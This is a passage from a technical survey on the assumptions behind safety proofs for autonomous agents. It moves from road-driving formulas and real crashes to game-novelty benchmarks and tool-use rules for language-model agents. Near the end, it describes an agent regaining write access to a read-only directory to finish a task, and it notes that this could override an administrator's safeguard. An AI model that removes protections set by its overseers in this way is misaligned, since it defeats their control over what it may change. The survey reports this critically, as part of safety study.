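The first rule needs a safe gap between two cars in the same lane. Let v_r be the speed of the rear car and v_f the speed of the front car. The gap depends on four further numbers: the rear car's response time ρ, its greatest acceleration a during that time, the least braking b it will apply afterwards, and the hardest braking B that it expects from the front car. In the reasonable worst case:

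1. The front car brakes at B and stops after v_f²/2B.
2. The rear car has not reacted yet and is still accelerating. During its response time it covers v_rρ + aρ²/2 and reaches the speed v_r + aρ.
3. The rear car then brakes at b and needs another (v_r + aρ)²/2b to stop.

The rear car must stop behind the front car, so the gap at the start must be at least

d = v_rρ + aρ²/2 + (v_r + aρ)²/2b − v_f²/2B

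or zero if this is negative. Comparing the stopping points is enough because b is smaller than B. Once the two cars have the same speed, the front car is the slower one from then on, and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

Suppose both cars drive at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The rear car responds within 0.5 seconds, may accelerate at 3 m/s² until then, and brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The front car is assumed to brake at no more than 8 m/s². The minimum safe gap is then 10 + 0.375 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 metres.

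When the gap falls below d, the rear car must make what RSS calls a proper response. It may accelerate at up to a for the time ρ, and must then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. It must not set off while the gap is unsafe. The proof that the rear car never hits the front car is an induction over time. As long as the gap is safe, the cars are not touching. From the moment the gap becomes unsafe, the formula guarantees that a proper response prevents a collision, and when the gap is safe again the argument repeats. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a machine-checked version of this argument in KeYmaera X, the theorem prover used for ACAS X.

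In heavy traffic, the car works out its proper response to each neighbour separately and obeys the strictest limit. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose their definitions so that these limits never conflict. If RSS also required a car to speed up when another vehicle approached fast from behind, the car could have to accelerate and brake at once.

A similar formula gives a safe sideways distance. Two cars are in danger only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways, and the direction that became unsafe last determines how they must respond. A car that closes in from behind has to brake, and a car that drifts towards its neighbour has to stop drifting.

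### A leader that stops at once

Suppose the front car hits a stationary lorry and stops instantly. The formula can no longer count on the 25 metres the front car was assumed to need for braking, so the safe gap grows from 43 metres to about 68. A rear car that kept the required 43 metres and then did only what RSS requires would hit the wreck at about 14 m/s (51 km/h), because its assumption about B was false.

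The rear car can brake harder than b, which is only the minimum it must apply. If it brakes at 8 m/s² after the half-second delay, it stops within 39 metres and misses the wreck. A cautious value for one parameter can therefore make up for an optimistic value for another, but only if the road is dry enough for hard braking.

Setting B to infinity would cover the lorry. As Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out, each car would then have to treat the car in front as if it were standing still, and normal traffic would be impossible. Raising B makes the model fit more real situations but also makes it less useful. They conclude that regulators should set such values, because the values determine what drivers may assume about each other.

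### If everyone keeps the rules

They also prove a stronger claim, which they call "utopia", that no cars collide if every car on a multi-lane road always responds properly. This holds because the rear car assumes that the car in front won't brake harder than B, and the front car's proper response includes staying within that limit. The assume-guarantee reasoning is circular, since each car relies on guarantees from the others, but it is sound here because "no cars collide" is a safety property.

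The rules also cover junctions and pedestrians. Where two routes cross, one has priority, but a car with priority must still brake for someone already in its way if it has room to stop. If another driver fails to respond properly, the car must brake or move aside to avoid a crash, provided it can do so without endangering a third car.

The utopia claim covers only road users. If a tree falls just in front of the leading car, the car may hit it even though its driver has followed every rule. Drivers also break the rules, so on real roads the theorem is mainly useful for determining who is to blame.

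### A standard without numbers

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which publishes technical standards, took up the idea of written assumptions in IEEE 2846-2022. The standard doesn't prescribe RSS or any other model. It lists the assumptions that every safety model for automated driving must at least consider. According to an overview by IEEE (2022), these are bounds on how other road users move, and they differ by situation:

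| Situation | Behaviour of others that needs a bound |
|---|---|
| Following someone | Hardest braking |
| Driving alongside someone | Sideways speed and acceleration, response time |
| Driving between two others | For the one behind: acceleration, weakest braking, response time |
| A pedestrian or cyclist crossing | Speed, how quickly they change direction, response time |
| Someone oncoming | Acceleration, weakest braking |
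| A junction with a clear view | Hardest and weakest braking, change of direction, response time |
| A junction with hidden road users | Hardest braking, acceleration forwards and sideways, change of direction |

The standard sets none of the values, so in effect it names B and leaves each developer to choose it. The behaviour to be bounded is anything "reasonably foreseeable", which IEEE defines as technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence. A front car that hits a stationary lorry seems to meet that definition. But the description of the car-following situation covers only cases in which a frontal collision is avoidable without an emergency manoeuvre, so it excludes the pile-up.

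*WG*, the web page of the IEEE working group that wrote the standard, also puts errors of perception and prediction outside the standard's scope. A developer can therefore comply with the standard and still build a car that misclassifies a pedestrian as a vehicle.

The group has since written two more documents. IEEE (2024), recommended practice 3321, gives developers methods for choosing values, updating them as a situation unfolds, and validating them. An amendment, 2846a, adds situations and road users. According to IEEE (2026), a status report from May 2026, the amendment's approved draft was on sale and the formal edition was planned for that summer. The group's eight voting members are Aurora, Denso, Foretellix, Nvidia, Qualcomm, Uber, Waymo and Zoox. Regulators attend only occasionally, as observers, so the companies that build and supply these cars negotiate the assumptions.

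### Where the car is meant to drive

Another way to keep an assumption true is to drive only where it holds. The operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of conditions in which an automated vehicle is meant to drive, such as roads, areas, speeds and weather. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) described one such domain in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber's test cars in Tempe, Arizona, could drive themselves at up to 45 mph on mapped routes along urban and rural roads, but not on highways. The domain included darkness but excluded heavy rain and snow.

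The car checked only part of this itself, and the operator was responsible for checking the weather. The car compared its sensor data with the stored map to confirm that it was on its route. Before it left the mapped area, it sounded an early alert to the operator. If she did not take over, it sounded another and gradually slowed down.

A driverless taxi has to detect bad weather itself and respond correctly. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, recalled its cars in May 2026 because on faster roads they might slow but not stop after detecting a flooded lane. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, describes a fault in the cars' response, since the sensors had found the water. According to NHTSA, Waymo's interim remedy was to shrink the operating domain by tightening its weather limits and updating its maps, and every affected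 car had the change by 20 April.

An ODD describes places and conditions but usually not what people there will do. The crash in Tempe happened well inside Uber's.

### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The road was dry and lit. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's own data:

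- **5.6 seconds before impact.** The radar detected her, and the software classified her as a vehicle.
- **5.2 to 2.7 seconds.** The classification switched several times between "vehicle" and "other". Each time, the software discarded the record of her movement and predicted that she would stay where she was. Whenever the label "vehicle" lasted, it predicted that she would drive along the next lane.
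- **2.6 seconds.** She became a bicycle, which the software also expected to stay put and then to follow the next lane.
- **1.2 seconds.** The software recognised that she was in the car's path. It then suppressed braking for one second, a pause that Uber had added because false alarms might cause violent manoeuvres.
- **0.2 seconds.** The pause ended. The permitted braking could no longer prevent the crash, so the software sounded an alert and began to slow down gently. It was not designed to brake hard just to soften a collision.

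The car hit her at 39 mph. Its operator had been looking down towards her phone.

According to the NTSB, the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". This false assumption about other road users would not have caused the crash without other faults. The software could predict that someone would cross mid-block if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian and tracked their movement. It never classified the pedestrian in the crash as one, which was a failure of perception. It also discarded her tracking history each time it changed her label, a design fault that Uber fixed after the crash.

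Uber had also assumed that its own operator would intervene, and it had switched off the emergency braking that Volvo builds into the car. The NTSB gave the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk among the contributing factors.

The car would not have been excused under RSS. With the values used above, a car at 20 m/s needs 68 metres to stop for something stationary. The Uber car was driving at that speed 3.9 seconds before impact, when it was 74 metres from the point of the collision and had been tracking her for more than a second. Under the RSS rule that right of way is given, not taken, a car that had detected that she was crossing would have had to brake.

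### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but struck her. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

Few reasonable assumptions would have allowed for the first impact, because another car put the pedestrian in the taxi's path. The dragging, however, happened because the taxi then pulled over. In its recall filing the following month, Cruise explained that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, so the taxi pulled out of traffic instead of staying where it was. The mistake was a perception error, but the fallback of pulling over is safe only if nobody is under the car. RSS covers avoiding collisions and has no rule for what a car should do in the seconds after one.

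### A police officer out of sight

AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* summarises Waymo's recall filing on a crash of 8 May 2026, which involved an officer directing traffic by hand. The officer signalled a Waymo car to stop at a junction, and it stopped. Passing traffic then briefly hid the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction.

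The car had detected the signal and obeyed it, but it behaved as if the instruction ended when the officer went out of view. A driver knows that the instruction stands until someone cancels it. The failure came from this assumption, and a better camera wouldn't have helped, because the officer really was out of view. A runtime monitor given the same percepts would probably miss the error too, since officers do sometimes walk away. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November.

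Waymo's trouble with school buses looks similar but has a different cause. American drivers must stay stopped while a school bus flashes its red lights. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo reported that its cars stopped for such buses and then set off again while the lights were still flashing, so nothing had vanished from view. The same filing mentions a feature designed to keep the cars from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. If that feature moved them on, the software ranked its actions wrongly, as did the two-plan robot that followed its path into an obstacle. In that case, an engineer could have found the fault by checking every combination of percepts, without knowing anything new about the world.

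The software fix may not have worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 cars on 9 November 2026 because most of the violations had come after the fix. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

Both kinds of fault have occurred at roadworks. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that its cars could drive at speed into freeway construction zones because they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, did not recognise the zone, or both. The company returned to freeways in the summer. In November the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred it from the state's freeways after more cars entered closed zones. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* adds that another car had tried to get round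 a highway patrol car that was deliberately holding traffic back. Waymo then stopped freeway trips throughout the country, shrinking its domain again.

### Law, habit or physics

IEEE 2846 leaves values for developers to choose, and they can take them from the law, from measurements of how people behave, or from the limits of physics. For the car in front, the choice makes less difference than one might expect. The table uses the same two cars as before, and its last column assumes that each car is 4.5 metres long.

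| Assumed hardest braking of the front car | Safe gap at 20 m/s | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | 28 m | 2,200 |
| 8 m/s² | 43 m | 1,510 |
| 10 m/s² | 48 m | 1,370 |
| Unlimited | 68 m | 990 |

Two of these values come from regulations. A German rule lets automated cars assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s². A United Nations regulation on lane-keeping systems treats braking above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre. That figure concerns the automated car's own braking, but IEEE reads it as a precedent for what is foreseeable. As an assumption about the car in front, 5 m/s² would be a poor choice. If that car braked at 8 m/s², a follower 28 metres behind it that braked at 4 m/s² would hit it at about 11 m/s.

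The German value is close to the physical limit. Police in Tempe calculated that the Uber car could brake at about 9 m/s² on average on that road. At 20 m/s, raising the assumed braking of the car ahead from 8 to 10 m/s² adds only five metres to the following distance, and hardly any braking manoeuvre can then violate the assumption. Another 20 metres would protect only against the car ahead hitting something, so the physical limit seems the right basis for the assumption.

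Pedestrians are harder. Suppose someone two metres from the car's path may step out at any moment at 1.5 m/s, reaching the path in t = 1.33 seconds. A car at a steady speed v can always either stop short of them or get its front past before they arrive only if v ≤ 2b(t − ρ). With the same braking and response time as before, that is 6.7 m/s, or 24 km/h. If the person might run at 4 m/s, the fastest jogging speed in one of the laboratory studies that IEEE reviewed, they arrive in half a second, before the car has begun to brake. No speed is then low enough, so a car that always allowed for this could never pass anyone on a pavement.

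Priority rules are the best argument for setting these assumptions by law. On a road with a pavement, RSS gives cars priority and lets them assume that nobody on the pavement will suddenly run out. If a pedestrian crosses against a red light in front of a car that has no room to stop, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues hold that the car is not responsible. Everybody can look up such a rule in advance, and a court can apply it afterwards. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) treats RSS as a set of social obligations and permissions, in which the line between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a society accepts. On that view, nobody can find the line by measurement, and legislators are better placed than engineers to draw it.

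The objection to assuming that road users obey the law is that people cross where it is forbidden, and they can be killed even when the car is not legally at fault. IEEE 2846 therefore includes road users who cross against a signal or take someone else's right of way. A model based on measured behaviour would have included pedestrians like the woman in Tempe, since people who cross between junctions are neither rare nor hard to observe.

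But measured speeds vary. IEEE's review of 30 documents contains average walking speeds at crosswalks of 1.5 and 1.93 m/s, a maximum of 4.6 m/s for people crossing illegally, and a running maximum of 12.4 m/s, which only elite sprinters reach. Somebody has to decide how rare a behaviour must be before a car may ignore it, because the standard's phrase "credible or measurable" does not set a threshold. The data can also go out of date, since more pedestrians may step into the road if they learn that driverless cars always yield.

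The three bases can be combined. The law can determine who has priority and who is liable, while the car slows down wherever measurements show that people ignore the law, such as outside a school. This loses the simplicity of RSS, which only requires a car to keep its distances. It also would not have covered the officer behind the passing traffic, because bounds on speed and braking can't express that a raised hand still applies.

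## Game-playing agents: when the rules of the world change

The IEEE's list of behaviours that need a bound does not include a police officer's raised hand. Even if it were added, an agent that works outdoors for long enough will meet something nobody listed. Researchers have studied this problem mostly in games, because a tester can change the rules without telling the agent and count how often it still wins. This section's main case is SAIL-ON, a programme of DARPA, the US Department of Defense's research agency.

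### What nobody recorded counts as false

An airline's database lists the flights that exist. If a clerk finds no entry for Air Canada flight 103 connecting Vancouver with Toulouse, she concludes that it doesn't. Reiter called this the closed-world assumption in *On Closed World Data Bases* (1977). If a positive fact p can't be proved from the database, its users assume ¬p. Under the open-world assumption, p would remain unknown.

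The closed-world assumption saves a great deal of writing. In one of Reiter's examples, four teachers and three students allow twelve statements of the form "a teaches B". Four are true, and the assumption supplies the denials of the other eight. In a real database the denials would far outnumber the facts. Reiter warned that the assumption presumes "there are no gaps in our knowledge" of the subject.

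Classical planners usually describe a situation by listing the facts that hold and treat everything else as false. In the logic-programming language Prolog, "not p" succeeds when the search for a proof of p fails, and many agent languages work the same way. The cruise-control agent accelerates if it believes accelerating is safe and has no belief that the driver is pressing a pedal. If the cable from the brake pedal's sensor breaks, the agent may not form that belief and may accelerate while the driver is braking.

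Suppose a hospital robot may drive from x to y if its database contains *corridor(x, y)* and does not contain *obstacle(x, y)*. The database holds two facts:

corridor(store, lift), corridor(lift, ward)

A planner finds the route from the store to the lift to the ward, and can prove from the rule and the facts that the robot will arrive. The proof turns "no obstacle is recorded" into "there is no obstacle". But the entry *obstacle(lift, ward)* could be missing for several reasons:

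- The camera has looked, and the corridor is empty.
- The camera has not looked yet.
- The camera is broken.
- Somebody has spilled a bucket of soapy water, and the image software has no label for that.

A programmer can handle the unchecked corridor and the broken camera by requiring a positive fact, *clear(lift, ward)*, which only a working camera can add. The robot then has to look before it commits to the route. The requirement does not help with the water, because the image software will report that the corridor is clear.

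The closed-world assumption can also produce contradictions. If a nurse reports an obstacle either at the lift or in the corridor, but doesn't know which, the database can prove neither location. Both are therefore treated as false, which contradicts the report. Reiter proved that this cannot happen in Horn databases, a large class that includes ordinary lists of facts and if-then rules. They avoid the contradiction because they don't allow either-or statements like the nurse's.

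*Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory* (Reiter, 1981) states a companion assumption, that only the individuals in the database exist. The rescue robot relied on this assumption when it concluded from its list of nine squares that the building was empty.

### Why nobody can finish the list

There is always another condition to add to the robot's rule, even if the robot already drives only when the floor is dry, the lights are on and the lift works. McCarthy explained this in *Circumscription* (1980) with the example of crossing a river in a rowboat, which requires oars and rowlocks that are present, unbroken and compatible. Anyone can think of further conditions, and a rule that included them all would be almost impossible to apply. McCarthy called this the qualification problem.

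He illustrated it with the puzzle of three missionaries and three cannibals who must cross a river in a boat for two. A man who hears the puzzle suggests walking to a bridge, since nobody said there wasn't one. When the puzzle-setter rules out bridges, the man proposes a helicopter. When he hears the official solution, he objects that the boat might leak or a sea monster might swallow it.

McCarthy's answer was to write the rule as "a boat can be used to cross a river unless something prevents it". A reasoner using a procedure he called circumscription then assumes that the only things preventing the crossing are those whose existence follows from the known facts. If no known fact implies a leak or a monster, the reasoner concludes that the boat is usable, but must withdraw that conclusion on learning of a leak. In ordinary logic, adding premises never invalidates a conclusion that already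 follows.

McCarthy held that circumscription gives valid conclusions about a puzzle, because by convention nothing exists in a puzzle beyond what it mentions, but that "in life it is a rule of conjecture". An environment model applies the puzzle's convention to the real world. A proof that uses the model is valid under that convention, and somebody has to judge whether the convention suits the place where the agent will work.

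### Monopoly with secret rules

DARPA's call for proposals, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty* (SAIL-ON, 2019), defined novelty as a situation that violates "implicit or explicit assumptions about agents, the environment, or their interactions". DARPA objected that researchers often tested their systems on novelties they had invented themselves. SAIL-ON therefore had some teams write software that generated novelties and other teams build agents, while a government team supervised the evaluation. The plan covered 42 months, starting in late 2019. The test worlds included Monopoly, a research version of Angry Birds called Science Birds, and a crafting game similar to Minecraft.

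A Monopoly trial consisted of 100 games against three opponents programmed by the evaluators. At some point the evaluators changed a rule for the remaining games, such as the number of properties in a colour set, the rent of a property with a hotel, or the order of properties on the board. According to *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (2025), the agent also had to signal once it was confident that something had changed. The evaluators kept their novelty generator secret, and the teams were expected not to exploit syntactic cues in the simulator.

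The evaluators measured three things:

- **Detection.** A trial counts as a success only if the agent reports the novelty after it appears and raises no false alarm before.
- **Delay.** The signal shows how long the agent took to notice.
- **Reaction.** The evaluators divide the agent's win rate after the change by a baseline agent's win rate before it.

The rule about false alarms is strict. An agent that raises a false alarm in 1 percent of games has only about a 60 percent chance of playing 50 games without one before the rules change. But a more cautious agent takes longer to detect a real change. Suppose the evaluators load a die so that it shows a six one time in three. In 12 rolls it will show about four sixes, but a fair die shows at least four in about one of every eight sets of 12 rolls. After 60 rolls, the agent should have seen about 20 sixes instead of 10, which is almost conclusive.

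### An agent that wins without noticing

Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues (2021), in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties*, report one round of this evaluation. Their agent looks only one move ahead, because one roll of the dice can ruin a longer plan. It values the resulting position by adding up the worth of its property, the rent it expects to gain or lose soon, the rent it expects in the long run, and the benefit of completing a colour set. The agent updates the rents, positions and dice probabilities used in this calculation. It reads new rents directly from the state of the game and estimates the dice probabilities from the rolls it sees.

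A fixed strategy would be fragile when the rules of a game change. *Detecting and Adapting to Novelty in Games* (2021) gives the example of a rule change that makes half the properties five to ten times more expensive. An agent that had learned to buy at the old prices would soon go bankrupt.

Before any change, the agent won 76 percent of its games and the best rival team's agent won 64 percent. The table gives the results, in percent, after changes that the evaluators had graded as easy, medium or hard.

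| Kind of novelty | Detected | Best rival | Games won | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes, such as rents | 90 / 90 / 75 | 80 / 90 / 20 | 70 / 94 / 62 | 62 / 69 / 46 |
| Representation, such as the order of properties | 52 / 32 / 32 | 3 / 13 / 20 | 75 / 78 / 82 | 58 / 51 / 68 |
| New classes of object or action | 40 / 47 / 48 | 20 / 20 / 24 | 71 / 65 / 29 | 58 / 62 / 43 |

The agent detected hard changes of representation in only a third of the trials, yet won 82 percent of its games. It recalculates the value of a position from the current board, so it could play well on a reordered board without detecting the change. With hard class novelties, it detected the change in about half of the trials but won only 29 percent of its games, barely more than the 25 percent that four equally good players would each win.

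Gopalakrishnan and colleagues couldn't say what went wrong because the evaluators did not reveal the novelties. Judging by the design, the cause may be that the calculation has an entry for every rent but none for a kind of property or action that nobody had thought of.

The detection figures also come from few trials. Values such as 90.32 and 3.33 percent look like 28 out of 31 and 1 out of 30, so a gap of ten points could be due to chance. The gaps in games won come from many more games.

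### A change in the world and a change the agent can perceive

Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, explain how an agent can miss a change and still do well. In their framework, the agent never has direct access to the state of the world, w. It receives only an observation x = P(w), where P stands for its sensors and any processing of their data. They distinguish three kinds of novelty:

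- **World novelty.** The state of the world differs from every state met so far by more than a threshold. In symbols, min D(w, w′) > δ, where w′ is the new state, w ranges over past states, and D measures how much two states differ for the task.
- **Observation novelty.** The same holds when D compares what the sensors deliver.
- **Agent novelty.** The agent's own software registers the observation as unfamiliar.

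One can occur without the others. A change that never reaches the sensors is imperceptible. If the agent mistakes a new situation for a familiar one, the novelty is ignored. A transmission error in a picture of an unchanged scene is a faux novelty, in effect a false alarm.

Boult and colleagues worked this out for CartPole, a simulation in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The world includes gravity, the masses, the length of the pole and the strength of the push. The agent observes only the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. A change in gravity still counts as an observation novelty because it changes how these four measurements evolve. No single reading would look odd, but a monitor that compares successive measurements, such as one derived with ModelPlex, could detect the change.

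They then tested an agent with a fixed internal model in changed worlds. The agent balanced the pole as well as before over a wide range of values for gravity and pole length, even though it was predicting with the wrong values. It got worse as a sideways force on the cart grew, and once that force exceeded the agent's own push of 10 units, no agent could have kept the pole up. Boult and colleagues measure the effect of such changes by regret, the agent's loss minus the loss of the best possible action. A novelty that causes no regret can safely go unnoticed, as the reordered Monopoly board did.

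They also claim that any procedure for generating novelties must be incomplete, because the worlds and changes it can produce form a closed world. The Monopoly agents had no information about what the generator could do, but its programmers knew. Good scores in SAIL-ON therefore show that an agent can cope with changes from that generator, but they are weaker evidence that it can cope with changes nobody has programmed.

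### Which novelties break a proof

The jogger who ran faster than V violated an explicit assumption of the ground robot's model. The model has a variable for the obstacle's speed, so a monitor can check whether that speed exceeds V. Other novelties involve things the model has no variable for. *Constraints on Theories of Open-World Learning* (2022) describes a drone in the Amazon rainforest whose rotor gets tangled in a spider's web and whose camera controller short-circuits in the humidity. The pylon-inspecting drone that Dinh and Holvoet verified had variables for its altitude, position and actions, but none for webs or humidity.

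A monitor may still detect the web. If the drone sinks to the ground without having executed its landing action, it violates a written assumption, and the monitor can report this even though the model doesn't include spiders. The damp camera is more dangerous because the monitor won't detect a controller that keeps sending the last good picture, just as it missed the ground robot's frozen sensor. A monitor can therefore detect something the model leaves out, provided that it disturbs something the model describes.

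Loosening the model so that the proof holds in more situations also makes such disturbances harder to detect. A monitor built from the cruise-control agent's unstructured model, for example, would never raise an alarm, because that model rules nothing out.

Some novelties leave a proof valid but make it irrelevant. DARPA's list of possible changes included a game's objectives. If the poorest player at the end now wins, a proof that an agent never goes bankrupt is still correct, but it verifies the wrong property.

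### A state for "anything else"

One reply is to include the unknown in the model, as an event called "other" or a class of unknown objects, much as McCarthy added the "something" that may prevent a crossing. But if "other" can have any effect, the next state may be a collision, and no safety property can be proved. So the modeller must assume some limit on objects nobody has seen, such as a maximum speed. Uber's test car in Tempe had a class called "other", and its software predicted that such objects would not move.

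For liveness proofs, the modeller also has to assume that the obstruction eventually ends.

The agent also needs a way to recognise that an object is unknown. An image classifier trained on a fixed set of labels tends to give an unknown object the nearest label, which is an example of what Boult and colleagues call ignored novelty. A proof that the agent stops for every unknown object therefore covers only the objects it classifies as unknown.

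### When there is nowhere to stop

An agent that switches to a cautious fallback doesn't need to identify the novelty, but the fallback must also be safe in the changed world. Pulling over was not safe in the case of Cruise's taxi. Some worlds, such as Monopoly, have no safe state, because a player who does nothing still has to pay rent.

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues' agent keeps a cash reserve. It rejects any move that would leave it with less than a minimum amount of cash, or unable to cover the highest rent it could face in the next round. If the evaluators triple the rents, the reserve grows with them, because the agent reads the rents from the board. The reserve would not account for a new kind of charge.

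### Repairing the model and proving it again

The most ambitious reply is for the agent to correct its own model. Langley (2019), in *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents*, defines the task. An agent has expertise that works in a certain range of environments, and then has limited experience of an environment in which sudden, unannounced changes make it perform worse. It must find out when the change occurred and what revised expertise would restore its performance. Langley lists four components that such an agent needs:

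- a performance element that pursues the goals;
- a monitoring element that compares observations with expectations;
- a diagnostic element that proposes and weighs possible causes;
- a repair element that revises only the part of the expertise at fault.

Diagnosis is probably the hardest part. If an underwater vehicle keeps veering to the right, the cause may be a cross-current or a misaligned propeller. The two need different corrections, which matters as soon as the vehicle turns round, because a current will then push it to its left. Langley rules out relearning everything by trial and error, since a physical vehicle cannot make millions of practice runs. He also assumes the change lasts, so a repair is worth making.

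He proposed testing such agents by plotting their performance over time, which should drop at each novelty and rise again as the agent adapts. He also hypothesized that agents recover more easily from changes to categories and attributes than from changes to interactions and capabilities. The Monopoly results don't settle this, because the evaluators' class novelties mixed new kinds of object with new kinds of action.

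Several systems carry out parts of this programme. *NovelGym* (2024) describes two of them. WorldCloner learns a symbolic model of the world before the change and uses it to detect novelties, and SPOTTER learns new actions when its planner can no longer find a solution. *RAPid-Learn* (2022) works in a 12-by-12 grid world inspired by Minecraft. When a step in the agent's plan fails, the agent learns by trial and error how to get past it, then reuses what it learned whenever that step fails again.

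A proof that the plan reaches its goal would assume that each step has its stated effect. A learned routine now has to produce that effect, and training makes this likely but doesn't prove it. In terms of the assume-guarantee rule, one component has been replaced by another whose guarantee nobody has proved.

If the repair changes the model, the old proof no longer applies and the checker must run again. That can take hours, during which the agent depends on its fallback. The check may also fail, leaving the agent with a program found to be unsuitable and no better one to replace it.

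Even a successful check proves only that the agent is safe in the repaired model, which may rest on a handful of observations. Estimating a new probability for a die is a modest repair, because the model already contained dice. When the world contains a new kind of thing, somebody or something has to invent a variable for it, connect the variable to the sensors, and decide whether the specification should mention it. (The section on guaranteed safe AI takes up proofs against learned models of the world.)

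### Agents whose assumptions nobody wrote down

An agent based on a large language model usually has no explicit model to repair. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested how such agents cope with novelty when they work through the command line. Their automated pipeline, AGNI, takes a task that an agent has already solved and analyses the solution for assumptions that the instructions do not mention, such as that a certain directory is writable. It then makes one of these assumptions false without changing the instructions or the grading. AGNI keeps the altered task only if the old reference solution fails, an adapted one succeeds, and a strong model solves it at least once.

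Altering the tasks lowered the average success rate of seven models from 84 to 53 percent on one set, from 64 to 38 on another, and from 56 to 40 on a third. On the first set, GPT-5.5 fell from 97 to 75 percent and GPT-OSS-120B from 79 to 29. Models that did better on the original tasks did not always do better on the altered ones. GPT-5.4-mini solved 95 percent of the original tasks and 62 percent of the altered ones, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 89 and 74 percent.

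When Singh and colleagues disclosed the change in the instructions without suggesting what to do about it, agents recovered a substantial part of the lost performance. Judging from the agents' records, the undisclosed changes appear to have often been visible too. Agents met evidence of the change but failed to work out its cause, and the weaker ones repeated the failed approach or gave up early. In Langley's terms, diagnosis and repair failed more often than perception. Training on 4,000 pairs of original and altered tasks improved results on new altered tasks, as did training agents to state whether each action was meant to inspect, diagnose, revise or verify.

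These figures show what happens once an assumption has failed, not how often assumptions fail, since AGNI discards changes that leave the old solution working. They may also overstate GPT-5.5's ability, because AGNI keeps only the altered tasks that GPT-5.5 has solved.

A safety engineer would also want to test whether an agent recognises when it should stop, which these tasks never reward because every altered task has a solution. In one example, a directory has become read-only, and Singh and colleagues suggest that the agent could adapt by restoring its own write access and finishing the task. That repair is sensible if the change was an accident, but it would override a safeguard if an administrator had made the directory read-only to protect it. The agent may not be able to tell from the files alone which of the two happened.

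## Language-model agents: guarantees about tool use

The agents that Singh and colleagues tested acted only through software, as most language-model agents do. They book flights, edit files and issue refunds by calling tools, which are programs with named operations and fixed kinds of input. A proof about such an agent still depends on assumptions about those programs and the people the agent serves, even though software looks easier to model than a road because people wrote it and often documented it.

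### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for bugs in three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each runs one service on several computers and has a machine-checked proof about how the computers keep their data consistent. In more than eight months of reading code and testing, the researchers found 16 bugs. None was in the protocols, the rules by which the computers agree, which were the hardest part and were covered by the proofs. Eleven were in the shim layer, the thin unverified code that connects the proved program to the network and the disk. Two were in specifications and three in verification tools.

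The shim bugs came from false assumptions about the network, the operating system or the machine:

- Chapar's algorithm assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates over a connection that can lose or duplicate messages. A duplicate of an old update could overwrite a newer one.
- Verdi's server assumed that one read from the network returns a whole request. When it returned part of one, the server crashed.
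- Verdi regularly saved a snapshot of its data, but it erased the old snapshot before the new one was safely on disk. A crash in between lost the data.
- When one Verdi server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the leading server ran out of stack memory and crashed. The function that failed was itself generated from verified code, but the proof did not cover memory.

One bug was in IronFleet's specification, which did not require each request to take effect exactly once. The program did ensure this, but when Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, the program still passed verification. The developers confirmed the gap but did not consider it a bug, because their definition of correctness did not include that guarantee. A worse fault was in IronFleet's build tool, which reported success for any program, including one that asserted "false", if the prover crashed.

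The study is also good evidence for verification. Fonseca and colleagues counted 12 protocol bugs in one year of reports on four unverified systems, though they warn against comparing the totals directly. IronFleet had the fewest unverified components of the three prototypes and no shim bugs. The remaining errors were mostly in a few hundred lines at the interface between verified and unverified code. The unverified part of an agent built on a language model is far larger, because no proof covers what the model will write.

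### Contracts for tools, rules for traces

Researchers therefore prove properties of the agent's tool calls rather than of the model. A tool contract has a precondition on a call's inputs and a postcondition on its result. For example, a payment tool's contract might require a positive amount and a valid payment method, and guarantee a confirmation number. This is assume-guarantee reasoning between the agent and the tool, in which the agent must meet the precondition and may then rely on the postcondition.

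A contract covers one call, but many company rules are about the order of several. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, write such rules as formulas about the trace, the list of calls an agent has made with their inputs and results. One airline rule says that the agent must check that no flight on a booking has been flown before it cancels the booking:

∀c: cancel. ∃c′: no_flown. c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.booking = c.booking ∧ c′.result = true

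One formula requires every call that cancels a booking to come after a call that checked the same booking and returned "true". Other formulas require a value to come from an earlier result, so that the agent cannot refund an amount the model made up.

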